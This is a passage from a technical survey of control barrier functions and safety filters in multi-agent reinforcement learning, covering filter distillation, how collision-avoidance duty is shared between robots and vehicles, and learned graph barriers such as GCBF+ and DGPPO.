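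### Dependence on the filter, and penalties for using it

Aliasing also explains why a policy can come to rely on its filter. The training data do not distinguish a proposed action slightly above the limit from an extremely dangerous one, so training does not steer the policy away from the dangerous one. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, to train teams of three simulated robots behind a filter. The robots had no collisions during training, but they collided in 98.3% of test episodes once the filter was removed.

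The usual remedy is an *intervention penalty*, which subtracts w‖u_nom − u_safe‖² from the reward. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.25 for the proposal of 2.5 and 1 for a proposal of 3, so the critic's value estimate again rises towards the limit. At the limit the penalty is zero, and the actor can learn from the ordinary reward from there. Markgraf and colleagues report that, in earlier work, penalties proportional to the correction often did better than constant penalties or none, including on real quadrotors.

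However, the penalty changes what the robot optimises. The critic's estimates also include future penalties, so the actor learns to avoid states where the filter often intervenes. With a large w, the robot may keep away from busy stretches of corridor that it could have crossed safely.

Training also depends on which action the algorithm records. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores the proposed action for training the policy, because the penalty depends on it, and the executed action for training the dynamics model, because that action moved the robot. In the Koopman experiments with a penalty, no run stalled when the critic was trained on proposed actions, but one in ten stalled when it was trained on executed actions.

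Other designs put the correction into the actor's training loss. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a loss that pulls each proposed action towards its filtered version. *FAITH* (2026), by contrast, has no safety term in the policy's objective, so safety and reward never compete there. It keeps its learned filter at deployment, which suits this design because a policy's dependence on a filter is dangerous only if the filter is removed.

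### Barriers as layers of the policy

A differentiable layer solves the quadratic program and computes how the solution changes with the policy's proposed action, so the policy and the correction can train as one network. According to *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025), this often gives better task performance than adding corrections after training. Computing the derivatives takes extra time, so the paper merges several barriers into one smooth approximation, for which a formula can replace the solver.

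The layer can also learn how early to intervene. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes BarrierNet, a layer that multiplies the function α in the barrier condition by a parameter. The proof of forward invariance requires only that this parameter be positive, so it still holds when training adjusts the parameter, as long as the program stays feasible. The paper also handles systems whose dynamics are nonlinear in the action. For these, the layer chooses the action's rate of change instead of the action, and the constraint is linear in that rate.

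### The barrier condition as a reward

Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, use the barrier only to score actions. They trained simulated automated vehicles to cross a four-way intersection. At each step they insert the vehicles' joint actions into the barrier condition and obtain a value ψ, which is negative if the condition fails. The penalty is

ρ(ψ) = −min(max(−ψ/ψ₀, 0), 1),

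so it grows in proportion to the violation and stops at −1 when the violation reaches the threshold ψ₀. Each vehicle receives the average of three penalties, one for each edge of the road and one for the other vehicles, plus a reward for progress.

The corridor example shows how this differs from a penalty on distance. At a gap of 4 metres, proposed speeds of 2.5 and 1.5 metres per second give ψ = −0.5 and ψ = 0.5, so only the first incurs a penalty. A distance penalty at that moment would be the same for both speeds, and also for a robot backing away.

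Xu and Alrifaee compared the barrier reward with rewards that penalise either short distances or a short time to collision. Over 60 seconds, a team scored a point for each vehicle that got through and lost one for each collision, with a deduction for rough driving. Averaged over all tested settings, the barrier reward scored 7.2, the time-to-collision reward −2.3 and the distance reward −2.8. With the best setting for each, they scored 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5 respectively. Since a well-tuned time-to-collision reward came close, much of the barrier reward's advantage is that it is easier to tune, with one safety setting where the others have two. The averages also depend on which settings Xu and Alrifaee chose to test.

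They also measured how strongly a filter would have corrected each policy's actions, without applying the correction. This figure was 1.3% for the best barrier policy, 1.9% for time to collision and 10.0% for distance. The combined score does not separate the remaining collisions from the successful crossings. Nothing prevented collisions during training, and the simulator returned the vehicles involved to an entrance.

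### The barrier as a constraint on a planner

A planner can reject dangerous actions before it proposes an action. PECTS, an algorithm by Kaypak and colleagues, starts with no model of the dynamics and no barrier, and learns both while the robot drives. Several neural networks each predict the next state as a mean μ and a covariance Σ. Another network learns the barrier h from nearby states that a laser scanner marks as safe or unsafe.

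At each step the planner samples many sequences of actions and simulates them with the learned networks. Every simulated step must satisfy

h(μ) − κ·h(x) − L√(tr Σ) ≥ 0,

where L limits how fast h can change from one state to the next, and tr Σ, the sum of the predicted variances, measures the uncertainty. If a sequence fails at some step, the planner replaces its opening part with that of a sequence that passed. It then executes the first action of the best surviving sequence. Planners of this kind often average the good sequences, but a plan that passes a pillar on the left and one that passes on the right average out to a collision. If five attempts find no permitted sequence, a recovery mode ignores the task and looks for the actions with the best safety margin.

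The guarantee depends on how accurate the learned model and barrier are. Kaypak and colleagues prove that the real system satisfies the barrier condition when the spare margin in the constraint exceeds L times the model's error. Early in training, that error is unknown and the barrier may be wrong, so the theorem does not guarantee safety in the first episodes. Their upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set also rises with the number of steps, K. With the κ = 0.95 and 1,000-step episodes of their simulations, κᴷ falls below 10⁻²² by the end of an episode, which makes the bound practically 100%. The simulated robots avoided fixed obstacles, planning 0.5 to 0.8 seconds ahead.

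### CBF-RL

Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL for humanoids, whose noisy sensors and limited on-board computing make a run-time filter awkward. They filter only in simulation. With a single constraint a·v ≥ b, where a = ∇h and b = −αh, the closest permitted velocity is the proposal v itself if it meets the constraint, and otherwise

v_safe = v + ((b − a·v)/‖a‖²)·a.

With this formula, they avoid solving an optimisation problem at every step of 4,096 parallel simulations. The formula comes from the continuous-time condition, but the simulator advances in discrete steps. For a robot that sets its velocity directly, they prove that the margin after k steps is at least (1 − αΔt)ᵏ·h(0) minus an error that vanishes as the step length Δt shrinks. The humanoid simulation used steps of 0.005 seconds.

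The simulated robot executes v_safe, but the reward scores the proposal:

r = min(a·v − b, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/s²) − 1,

where s sets the scale. The first term is proportional to the violation of the barrier condition. The rest is an intervention penalty that never goes below −1, so it cannot swamp the task reward. In the corridor, a proposal 0.5 metres per second above the limit, with s = 0.5, would score −0.5 − 0.63 = −1.13. Because the first term keeps growing with the violation, the slope does not flatten.

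Yang and colleagues tested each ingredient in a flat simulated world where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. These are the success rates over 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Tested with a filter | Tested without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

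When run without the filter, a policy trained with the filter alone did worse than one trained the ordinary way. The reward term accounts for nearly all of the success without the filter, since the gap between training with both (92.7%) and with the reward term alone (91.9%) could be due to chance. The filter more clearly helped during training, by making it safer and speeding up learning. It may also have helped the policy handle disturbances. When random disturbances scaled to 20% of top speed pushed the robot, the policy trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with the reward term alone.

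The Unitree G1 then ran with no filter. Under one policy, the robot was commanded to walk into obstacles, which it located with a camera and approximated as cylinders. It changed its velocity and walked around them. For stairs, the barrier was the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser. The robot climbed without seeing the stairs, relying on measurements of its joints and motion. It climbed steps 0.3 metres high. With a policy trained without the barrier, it caught its feet on steps of that height and stumbled. The robot trained with the barrier also climbed concrete stairs outdoors. These demonstrations had no measured failure rate, and none of the obstacles moved.

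### Distilling the filter into a team's policies

The case for removing the filter is stronger for a team of robots. A joint filter needs every robot's state and proposed action, and 20 robots form 190 pairs that must not collide. Gadipudi and colleagues measured 16.9 milliseconds per step for the joint filter with 20 robots, a third of the time available, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for each robot's own policy.

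The method addresses two effects of the filter. To address the first, aliasing, it replaces SAC with implicit Q-learning, which learns values only for actions the robots executed and so never has to estimate the value of an unsafe proposal. The policy imitates the executed actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected.

The second effect is that a filter that prevents near-collisions also keeps them out of the data. At each update, Gadipudi and colleagues therefore take 256 states, many of them artificial, with robots heading for an obstacle, a wall or each other from less than 0.6 metres away. In those states, they pass a simple goal-seeking controller's actions through the filter and train the policy to imitate the result. This is called *distillation*, in which one network learns to reproduce another system's outputs. No robot enters the artificial states, so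 training remains free of collisions.

When each robot sensed only its surroundings, the filter-free policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with one or three robots, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about one in 600. In the hardest setting, with three robots that control their acceleration and four obstacles, CBF-RL collided in 44% of episodes. The comparison is not entirely fair to CBF-RL, because Yang and colleagues built it for single robots and the version tested here used a different learning algorithm. This version reached at most 13% of its goals even with its filter on. Its reward penalises every approach to a constraint, which is unavoidable in a crowd.

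Removing one ingredient at a time shows where the safety comes from:

| Training | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Implicit Q-learning only | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| SAC only | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |

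The policies had trained only in teams of three. Most of their safety came from imitating the filter, and the policy trained without reward was the safest in a crowd. Training with reward made the robots better at reaching their goals but more likely to collide. When Gadipudi and colleagues cut the weight on distillation to a fifth, teams of three reached 97.9% of their goals instead of 93.4%, still without collisions, but collisions among 16 robots rose to 36%.

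### What is proved without the filter

Yang and colleagues say that their policies "internalize" safety, but in their test, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. If a policy had internalized safety in the strict sense, the filter would never change its action in any state it reaches, so removing the filter would make no difference. The paper's theorem covers only the filtered simulation.

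Gadipudi and colleagues prove a safety bound for the unfiltered policy. They define ν as the amount by which an action violates the barrier condition. For robots that set their velocity directly, if ν never exceeds some value, the margin h never falls below minus that value divided by α. As with the wheel error in the corridor, a bounded error reduces the margin by a bounded amount, and the loss does not accumulate. With their α of 3 and an extra margin of 0.075 metres around obstacles, the robot cannot collide with an obstacle while ν stays below 0.225 metres per second.

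But nobody can check ν in every state before deployment. Their second result replaces this worst case with an average. The chance that a robot has hit a given obstacle at a given step is at most

C·E[ν²]/0.225²,

where the average is over the states used for distillation and C measures how much more often the deployed robots visit any kind of state than the training did. For their policies trained with five robots and four obstacles, the typical ν was about 0.05 and C was at most 0.83, which gives roughly 4% per step. Summed over an episode of up to 1,000 steps, that guarantees nothing. The measured collision rate was 0.7% of episodes, so the evidence that these policies are safe comes from the test runs much more than from the bound.

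Gadipudi and colleagues also had to run the finished policies to measure C. Around people, C would depend on their behaviour and could rise if they crowded the robot in ways the artificial states did not include.

For robots that control acceleration, the corresponding bound has an additional error term that can use up most of the margin, so the paper relies on measurement there. The flight tests used these policies on groups of three and five small Crazyflie quadrotors, with a motion-capture system supplying the positions. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other, two drones touched in a narrow opening. The policy had steered them together, and they had followed its commands accurately.

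There is less reason to risk running the policy without the filter when a single robot has one constraint, because the filter is then a one-line formula. In the CBF-RL tests, the policy trained with both the filter and the reward term did best when the filter stayed on.

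## Dividing the duty to avoid collisions between agents

A safety filter can change only its own robot's action, but the distance between two moving agents depends on what both of them do. Replace the pedestrian in the corridor with a second robot. The robots drive towards each other at speeds u₁ and u₂, which they set directly, and must stay 1 metre apart, so h = g − 1 and ḣ = −(u₁ + u₂). With a rate constant of 1 per second, the barrier condition is

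u₁ + u₂ ≤ g − 1.

When the two robots are 4 metres apart, the inequality lets them approach each other at a combined speed of up to 3 metres per second. It does not determine which robot slows down, since speeds of 1.5 and 1.5 satisfy it, as do 3 and 0, or 4 and −1, where the second robot backs away. With the pedestrian, the robot measured the pedestrian's speed and used whatever remained of the limit. Two robots that choose their speeds at the same moment cannot both do that, so they need a rule for dividing the 3 metres per second.

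### Central control and the half split

Under central control, one computer receives every robot's state and nominal action. It solves a single quadratic program for the actions that satisfy every pair's barrier condition and change the nominal actions least in total. If the two robots propose 2.5 and 1 metres per second, together they exceed the limit by 0.5, and the program takes 0.25 from each. *Control Barrier Certificates for Safe Swarm Behavior* (Borrmann, Wang and colleagues, 2015) presents filters of this kind for swarms of robots. It calls the conditions barrier certificates, but they screen actions as a CBF does.

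The central program grows quickly, because N robots form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) reports that it took 238 milliseconds per step for 100 robots, even after leaving out pairs too far apart to matter. When each robot solved its own small program, a step took 8 milliseconds.

For robots to compute separately, the pair condition must be split into one condition per robot. Splitting it in half allows each robot 1.5 metres per second at a gap of 4 metres. If both comply, their speeds add up to at most 3, and neither needs to know what the other will do. However, the split can slow robots more than safety requires. If one robot proposes 2.5 metres per second and the other proposes 1, the first must slow to 1.5, so the pair closes at 2.5 although 3 would be safe. Wang and colleagues simulated 20 robots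 that started on a circle and swapped places with those opposite. The robots avoided collisions without central coordination, but they moved much more slowly near each other.

Now suppose the other actor ignores its share and keeps moving at 2 metres per second. The robot starts at its permitted 1.5 metres per second, so the gap closes at 3.5, which exceeds the limit. The robot's half of the limit shrinks with the gap, so the robot slows down, stops after about 1.1 seconds, when the gap is 1 metre, and then backs away too slowly to escape. The other actor runs into it about 1.7 seconds after the start, even though the robot never exceeded its half.

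Giving each robot the whole duty fails for a different reason. If each robot in the corridor assumes the other is standing still, each allows itself to move at 3 metres per second, so they approach each other at 6. In *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, Jankovic and Santillo (2020) simulated two such agents, which controlled their own acceleration. Each knew only its own intended acceleration and checked whether that alone was safe. The agents collided, even with updates every 50 milliseconds, because each calculated that it could safely speed up.

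Jankovic and Santillo's preferred remedy is a predictor-corrector method. Each agent computes actions for all the agents, carries out its own, and compares the action it expected from each neighbour with the one it observed. It then uses the difference in its next calculation. For two agents, the error in enforcing the barrier condition is proportional to the time step, even if one does not cooperate and the other has to do all the avoiding. In random trials with five agents, the method performed as well as central control. They have no general proof for more than two agents.

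### Shares by braking ability

Equal shares suit equal robots. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, considered teams in which some robots can brake harder than others. For two robots that approach head-on, their pairwise barrier is

h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)(g − D)) − c,

where a₁ and a₂ are the acceleration limits, D is the required distance and c is the closing speed. The square root is the highest closing speed that the two robots, braking together, can still reduce to zero before the gap shrinks to D. With limits of 3 and 1 metres per second squared, a gap of 4 metres and a required distance of 1 metre, it is 4.9 metres per second.

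On the border, where h = 0, the barrier condition requires a combined braking of a₁ + a₂, here 4 metres per second squared. An equal split would require each robot to brake at 2, which the less agile one cannot do. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the condition in the proportions a₁/(a₁ + a₂) and a₂/(a₁ + a₂), so that the more agile robot brakes at 3 and the other at 1, the most each can manage. In one version of the method, robots do not know their neighbours' limits and estimate them from observed motion. The team tested the approach on one Magellan Pro robot and three smaller Khepera III robots.

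These shares do not prevent infeasibility when a robot has several neighbours. In the 2017 paper, a robot whose program has no solution brakes as hard as it can until it stops. A stricter barrier keeps the robots far enough apart for this, but the supporting lemma covers only two robots that start braking at the same time. Jankovic and Santillo object that a braking fallback works only if all agents use it together. In their simulation of the half split, two agents passed a stationary third from opposite sides. The middle agent's program became infeasible, and braking had no effect because the agent was already stationary. The other two still had solutions, which assumed that the middle agent would do its share of the avoidance. It could not, so they kept moving and hit it.

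### Shares learned from drivers

People divide this duty without agreeing on a formula. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, inferred their shares from recorded behaviour. They model two drivers as if a joint filter chose the actions that minimise

γ₁(u₁ − u₁,des)² + γ₂(u₂ − u₂,des)²

subject to the pair's barrier condition, where u_des is what a driver would do on an empty road and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. A low γ makes deviation cheap, so a driver with a low γ gives way more. If both robots in the corridor want 2.5 metres per second, they have to give up 2 between them. With γ₁ = 0.25 and γ₂ = 0.75, the first gives up 1.5 and the second 0.5. The learning algorithm runs this in reverse, adjusting the weights until the predicted actions match the recorded ones. A small neural network lets the weights depend on the cars' relative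 position and speed.

The recordings came from pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. Where a faster car came from behind and overtook, the model assigned the slower car more of the responsibility, as the drivers had done. It failed on trials where the cars started side by side at equal speed and either driver might go first. For those trials it learned equal shares in every state, which is an average over drivers who yielded and drivers who did not, and may not describe any of them.

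The inferred shares also depend on a guess about what each driver wanted. Remy and colleagues used a hand-tuned formula for the desired actions, because recordings show only what drivers did. A driver who had planned to slow down anyway would look considerate if the formula did not account for that plan.

Designers can also choose each agent's share of the duty themselves. Lyu's *Safe Interactive Autonomy for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) bases the shares on how selfish each agent is or on the estimated risk it faces. Hegde and Bouroche's *Safe CAV lane changes using MARL and control barrier functions* instead makes connected vehicles decide in a fixed order. Their design assumes perfect communication and leaves out human drivers.

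### The Backup-Horizon CBF

Xu and colleagues' Backup-Horizon CBF, a filter for automated vehicles in dense urban traffic, addresses both the division of the duty to avoid collisions and the infeasibility that affected the earlier splits. It measures margins from the vehicles' exact rectangular outlines. The margin between two vehicles is the distance between their rectangles minus a clearance of 10 centimetres. If the rectangles overlap, the distance is the negative of the overlap depth. Each vehicle also has a margin to each edge of its lane, with a clearance of 2 centimetres.

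Every tenth of a second, the filter predicts what would happen if all vehicles braked as hard as they can while steering along the centre of their routes. This backup policy has two useful properties. Each vehicle's manoeuvre depends only on its own state and route, and it ends at a standstill after a known number of steps, N. At the speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, with braking at 6 metres per second squared, 26 steps are enough. For each margin h, the *backup value* is

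B(x) = the smallest value of h(ξ_t) for t = 1, …, N,

where ξ_t is the predicted position and heading of the vehicles after t steps. A state is certified if every margin is non-negative now and every backup value is non-negative too. The filter permits the actions u for which

h(ξ_t(u)) ≥ κ·B(x) for t = 2, …, N.

Here ξ_t(u) is the prediction if the vehicles apply u now and start braking one step later. The condition begins at t = 2 because, in the vehicle model, an action changes the speed first and the position one step later. Together, these inequalities imply B(x(k+1)) ≥ κ·B(x(k)), which is the discrete-time barrier condition applied to the smallest predicted margin instead of the present one.

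*Recursive feasibility* means that the filter has a permitted action now and at every later step. The proof extends the argument for a single robot's backup policy. In a certified state, if every vehicle brakes, each margin stays at or above its backup value, so braking satisfies the inequalities for all pairs and lane edges at once. If the vehicles apply some other permitted action, all backup values stay non-negative, so the next state is also certified. By induction, no collision occurs at any sampling instant. The constraints cannot conflict as they did for the robot caught between two people, because braking by every vehicle satisfies them all.

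### Shares that hold over a whole time step

So far the condition applies to the vehicles jointly. Splitting it in half between two vehicles is exact in continuous time, because ḣ is a sum of one term per vehicle, but not over a tenth of a second. Each vehicle can keep its distance from where the other would be if the other braked, and the two can still come too close when neither brakes. Turning makes this worse because it changes which sides of the rectangles face each other.

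Xu and colleagues solve this by fixing the direction of measurement in advance. Each vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step, so both vehicles of a pair can compute both braking predictions. For each predicted step t, they take the direction of the shortest line between the two predicted rectangles. Along that direction, the pair has a budget of

η_t = d_t − 0.1 − κ·B,

where d_t is the distance between the rectangles in metres. Each vehicle may come closer to the other than its own braking prediction by at most its share of η_t. Suppose that d_t is 2.1 metres, B is 1 metre and κ is 0.5. The budget is then 1.5 metres. With shares of two thirds and one third, the first vehicle may come 1 metre closer and the second 0.5. That leaves 0.6 metres, which is the clearance plus κ·B.

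Any two shares that add up to 1 preserve the guarantee, so the choice affects only efficiency. Xu and colleagues give vehicle i the share

ρᵢ = (fᵢ + ℓ)/(fᵢ + fⱼ + 2ℓ),

where fᵢ is how far the other vehicle lies ahead of i, or zero if it lies behind, and ℓ is a car length of 4.6 metres. A car that follows another at 10 metres gets 76% of the budget. A half split would reserve half of it for the car in front, which is driving away and cannot use it.

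In a certified state, a vehicle can satisfy its inequalities by braking, whatever the others do in that step. It can therefore brake alone without disrupting the division of the duty to avoid collisions, which removes the weakness that Jankovic and Santillo found in earlier fallbacks.

Computing the closest permitted action is a nonconvex problem, and a solver may return an action that violates the inequalities. The filter therefore solves a quadratic program with approximate, linear constraints and checks the resulting action against the exact inequalities. If the action fails, the filter adds the violated constraints and solves again, at most three times. If no action passes, the vehicle brakes, which always passes the check.

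### Four stages of testing

The tests took place in simulation, on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection in Aachen, Germany.

In the first stage, Xu and colleagues used the condition as a reward and compared this backup-horizon reward with a time-to-collision reward and a one-step barrier reward. They trained ten policies with each and ran them without a filter. On the training map, the policies had 0.05, 0.86 and 0.71 collisions per kilometre, respectively, and vehicles reached their exits at about the same rate under all three rewards. On a map the policies had never seen, the collision rates were 0.59, 1.27 and 1.61. The longer horizon therefore makes a much better training signal, but a policy that collides once every 1.7 kilometres on a new map still needs a filter. Training was also unsafe, since even at the end of it, policies with the backup-horizon reward collided about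 once every two kilometres while exploring.

The second stage used ten policies that drove fast and collided often, each run behind different filters. Each filter had 60 runs of one simulated minute, half of them on unseen maps. A run lost its guarantee if the vehicles left the certified set at any step.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks to braking per 1,000 vehicle steps | Milliseconds per step |
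|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | – |
| One-step condition, exact shapes | 0.61 | 60 | – | 8.0 |
| Backup CBF with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 15.5 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF, half split | 0 | 4 | 4.7 | 14.2 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF, simplified shapes | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF, central | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 80.6 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 12.3 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 12.6 |

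The look-ahead prevents the collisions, while exact outlines mainly halve the number of fallbacks. Vehicles with simplified outlines and the full horizon did not collide, but vehicles with exact outlines and only a one-step condition did. The half split caused no collisions, but in four runs it let vehicles reach states from which braking was no longer certain to work. Model predictive shielding, which switches to full braking whenever a proposal fails the check, was just as safe and let almost as many vehicles through, but it braked about twenty times as often. Central control brought no benefit here, and with 20 or more vehicles it took longer than the available tenth of a second.

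In the third stage, the same unsafe policies continued training with the filter on and a penalty for interventions. None of the 20 training runs had a collision. Training without a filter, using the time-to-collision reward, caused 2.29 collisions per kilometre. When the researchers removed the filter after training, the retrained policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, down from 0.89. Training with model predictive shielding instead gave the same rate, so the improvement is not specific to the new barrier. When switched back on, the filter changed 6.1% of the policies' actions, down from 13.7% before retraining.

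The fourth stage compared the filtered policies with 1,264 human drivers whom a drone had recorded over 115 kilometres at the roundabout. Xu and colleagues replaced every recorded vehicle with a controlled one that entered at the same time and speed and followed the same route. They used only stretches of the recording without pedestrians or cyclists. The median travel time fell by 14%, from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, and no vehicle collided. This result compares fully automated traffic with fully human traffic. They left mixed traffic to future work.

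This distinction matters because of how the policies saved time. About 90% of the saving came before the vehicles merged into the ring. Human drivers had an even chance of entering ahead of a circulating car that was 3.9 seconds away, while the policies had an even chance at 1.4 seconds. The filter has no rule about right of way, so it allows any entry it can certify, even if the circulating car then has to brake. In one case, a circulating car slowed from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second to let another in. The policies also gave a rougher ride, with a median jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) about four times that of the human drivers.

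### When one driver is a person

The decentralised theorem assumes that all vehicles cooperate and share their states, routes and parameters over a reliable connection without delay. It also assumes that they move as the model predicts and start in a certified state. If a message arrives late, the proof no longer holds, because the two vehicles may compute different directions and budgets, and their shares of the duty to avoid a collision may not add up to the whole. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 1.4 metres in one time step, which is 14 times the clearance between vehicles.

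A human driver breaks more of these assumptions. The person's car does not broadcast its route, so the filter cannot tell whether it will leave the roundabout at the next exit or continue round the ring, and has to guess when predicting how the car would brake. The person does not keep to a share of the budget either. In the example with a budget of 1.5 metres, suppose the automated vehicle uses its 1 metre, and the person comes 1.2 metres closer than predicted instead of 0.5. The predicted gap of 2.1 metres becomes an overlap of 10 centimetres along the line between them. An automated vehicle can therefore satisfy every inequality it was given and still reach a state where braking by both cars would come too late, and from there the fallback has no guarantee. Two automated vehicles that keep satisfying their conditions with each other are still protected from colliding with each other, but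 not with the person.

According to *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), barriers that agents enforce by exchanging information usually assume cooperation, while other work plans for the worst case. In worst-case planning, the robot takes on the whole duty to avoid a collision and must assume a limit on what the other actor might do. If the robot in the corridor assumes an approach speed of up to 2 metres per second, it limits its own speed to 1 metre per second at a gap of 4 metres, and the actor that ignored its half of the duty can no longer cause a violation. If the robot has to allow for 3 metres per second, it must be stationary at that distance.

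## Learned barriers and policies for large groups of agents

The filters described so far start from a hand-written formula for the distance between two agents. Every neighbour adds another condition, and in a crowd a robot may have no action within its actuator limits that satisfies all the conditions. Even a valid barrier for one pair is difficult to write by hand for quadrotors, whose dynamics are nonlinear.

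Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to act as the barrier. Qin, Zhang and colleagues presented an early method in *Learning Safe Multi-agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*. It learns the barrier and the policy together and can run on any number of agents. A later line of work that represents each agent's surroundings as a graph has become the usual point of comparison.

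### Turning the barrier conditions into a loss

A barrier must be positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and the policy must satisfy the barrier condition. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, turn each requirement into a penalty and add the penalties up over sampled states:

- max(0, γ − h) at states labelled safe,
- max(0, γ + h) at states labelled unsafe,
- η·max(0, γ − ḣ − αh) at all states.

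The small positive number γ is the margin by which the conditions must hold, and η is the weight of the third penalty. If γ is 0.1 and the network outputs h = 0.3 for a state in which two robots overlap, the second penalty is 0.4, and training lowers h there. With the same γ, at another state where h = 0.3, ḣ = −0.5 and α = 1, the third penalty is η times 0.3. Training can reduce it by changing the barrier or the policy, because ḣ depends on both. ḣ also depends on the neighbours' actions, so the same update adjusts their behaviour.

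A robot that has not hit anyone yet may already be unable to stop in time. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulate the policy from the previous training round for a fixed number of steps, and label a state safe only if the agent stays safe throughout the simulation. This accounts for actuator limits without calculating the safe set exactly, which would take too much computation. The label can still be wrong if a collision would occur just after the simulation ends.

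### A neighbourhood as a graph

In a graph control barrier function, the nodes are the agents and the points where their laser range-finder (lidar) beams hit obstacles. An edge connects an agent to each node within its sensing radius R and carries their relative position, plus relative velocity where the dynamics require it. A network encodes each edge as a list of numbers. An *attention* layer then gives each neighbour a weight, with weights summing to 1, and a final network turns the weighted sum of the encodings into h. Because the sum can have any number of terms, the same network works for an agent with two neighbours or ten.

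The proof of forward invariance could fail when neighbours enter or leave an agent's range. For example, if h jumped from 0.2 to −0.1 when another robot came into range, the agent would leave the certified set through no action of its own. The definition therefore requires that a node at distance R or more affect neither the value of h nor its slope, so a new neighbour's influence grows smoothly from zero as it approaches.

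With this condition, Zhang and colleagues prove that one graph CBF can certify a team of any size. If every agent starts in the certified set and satisfies the barrier condition, no agents collide. The training loss did not enforce the condition at the sensing radius R, but in recorded trajectories the attention weights still fell towards zero near R. The weights come from a softmax, which can make them tiny but never exactly zero, so the network meets the condition only approximately.

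### GCBF+ and its scale

The policy must also guide the agents to their goals. During training, a simple nominal controller steers each agent towards its goal, and a central quadratic program corrects all the agents' actions using the latest learned barrier. The policy network learns to imitate the corrected actions, a form of filter distillation. After training, each agent runs the network on its own neighbourhood, without the central program.

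The first version of the method, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), imitated the uncorrected nominal actions instead. The safety and progress objectives then conflicted, and the total loss could not reach zero unless the nominal controller was already safe. That version also ignored actuator limits, could deadlock because of how it switched between two controllers, and was proved only for a fixed number of agents. In crowded two-dimensional worlds, its success rate was close to 20%, compared with over 95% for GCBF+. With complex nonlinear dynamics, the rates were below 10% and over 55%.

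Zhang and colleagues trained GCBF+ with 8 agents and tested it with over 1,000. With obstacles, they also trained with 8 agents and tested with up to 128. On nonlinear systems such as Crazyflie drones, GCBF+ performed up to 20% better than the best hand-written barrier with up to 256 agents, and up to 40% better than leading reinforcement learning methods with 1,024 agents. The real flights used far fewer drones. MIT's *GCBF+* project page shows eight drones swapping places, six doing so around obstacles, and four docking on moving targets.

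In *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, Wang, Shu and colleagues later tested GCBF+ with 256 and 1,024 agents in an area of fixed width and found that its performance fell rapidly as they added obstacles. Some agents got stuck beside obstacles and others collided. They attribute this to the nominal controller, which ignores safety, and to a correction computed only one step ahead. Their method, HJB-GNN, learns a long-run value of each position relative to the goal together with the graph barrier. It was also trained on eight agents and did better in all of these comparisons.

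### DGPPO: a barrier from the policy's own future

GCBF+ requires a known model of the dynamics and a nominal controller that can do the task. Both may be missing when, for example, several robots push a box together. Most of the same team removed both requirements in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025). Their method, DGPPO, learns from sampled experience in discrete time.

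Let h(x) be an ordinary safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest robot minus the required distance. For a fixed policy without randomness, define the *constraint value* as the smallest margin that will occur if all agents follow the policy from now on:

V(x) = the smallest value of h(x(k)) over all k ≥ 0.

This is the backup-policy construction with the current policy as the backup manoeuvre. Suppose the margins along a run are 3, 2, 0.5 and then 1 forever. V is 0.5 from the start through the closest approach, then rises to 1. As with any backup manoeuvre, V never falls along the policy's own path, so it satisfies the discrete-time condition V(x(k+1)) ≥ κ·V(x(k)) wherever V is non-negative. The algorithm can learn V like any other value function, by running the policy and fitting a network to the results.

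This barrier certifies only states from which the current policy is already safe. Training then searches for better actions that reduce V by no more than the condition allows. Zhang and colleagues use κ = 0.7, so if V is now 1, it must be at least 0.7 in the next state. An action that leads to a state where V is 0.6 falls short by 0.1.

The policy update depends on this shortfall:

1. Where there is none, the algorithm makes actions that served the task well more likely, as ordinary proximal policy optimisation (PPO) would.
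2. Where there is one, it ignores the task and makes the action less likely, in proportion to the shortfall times a weight ν.

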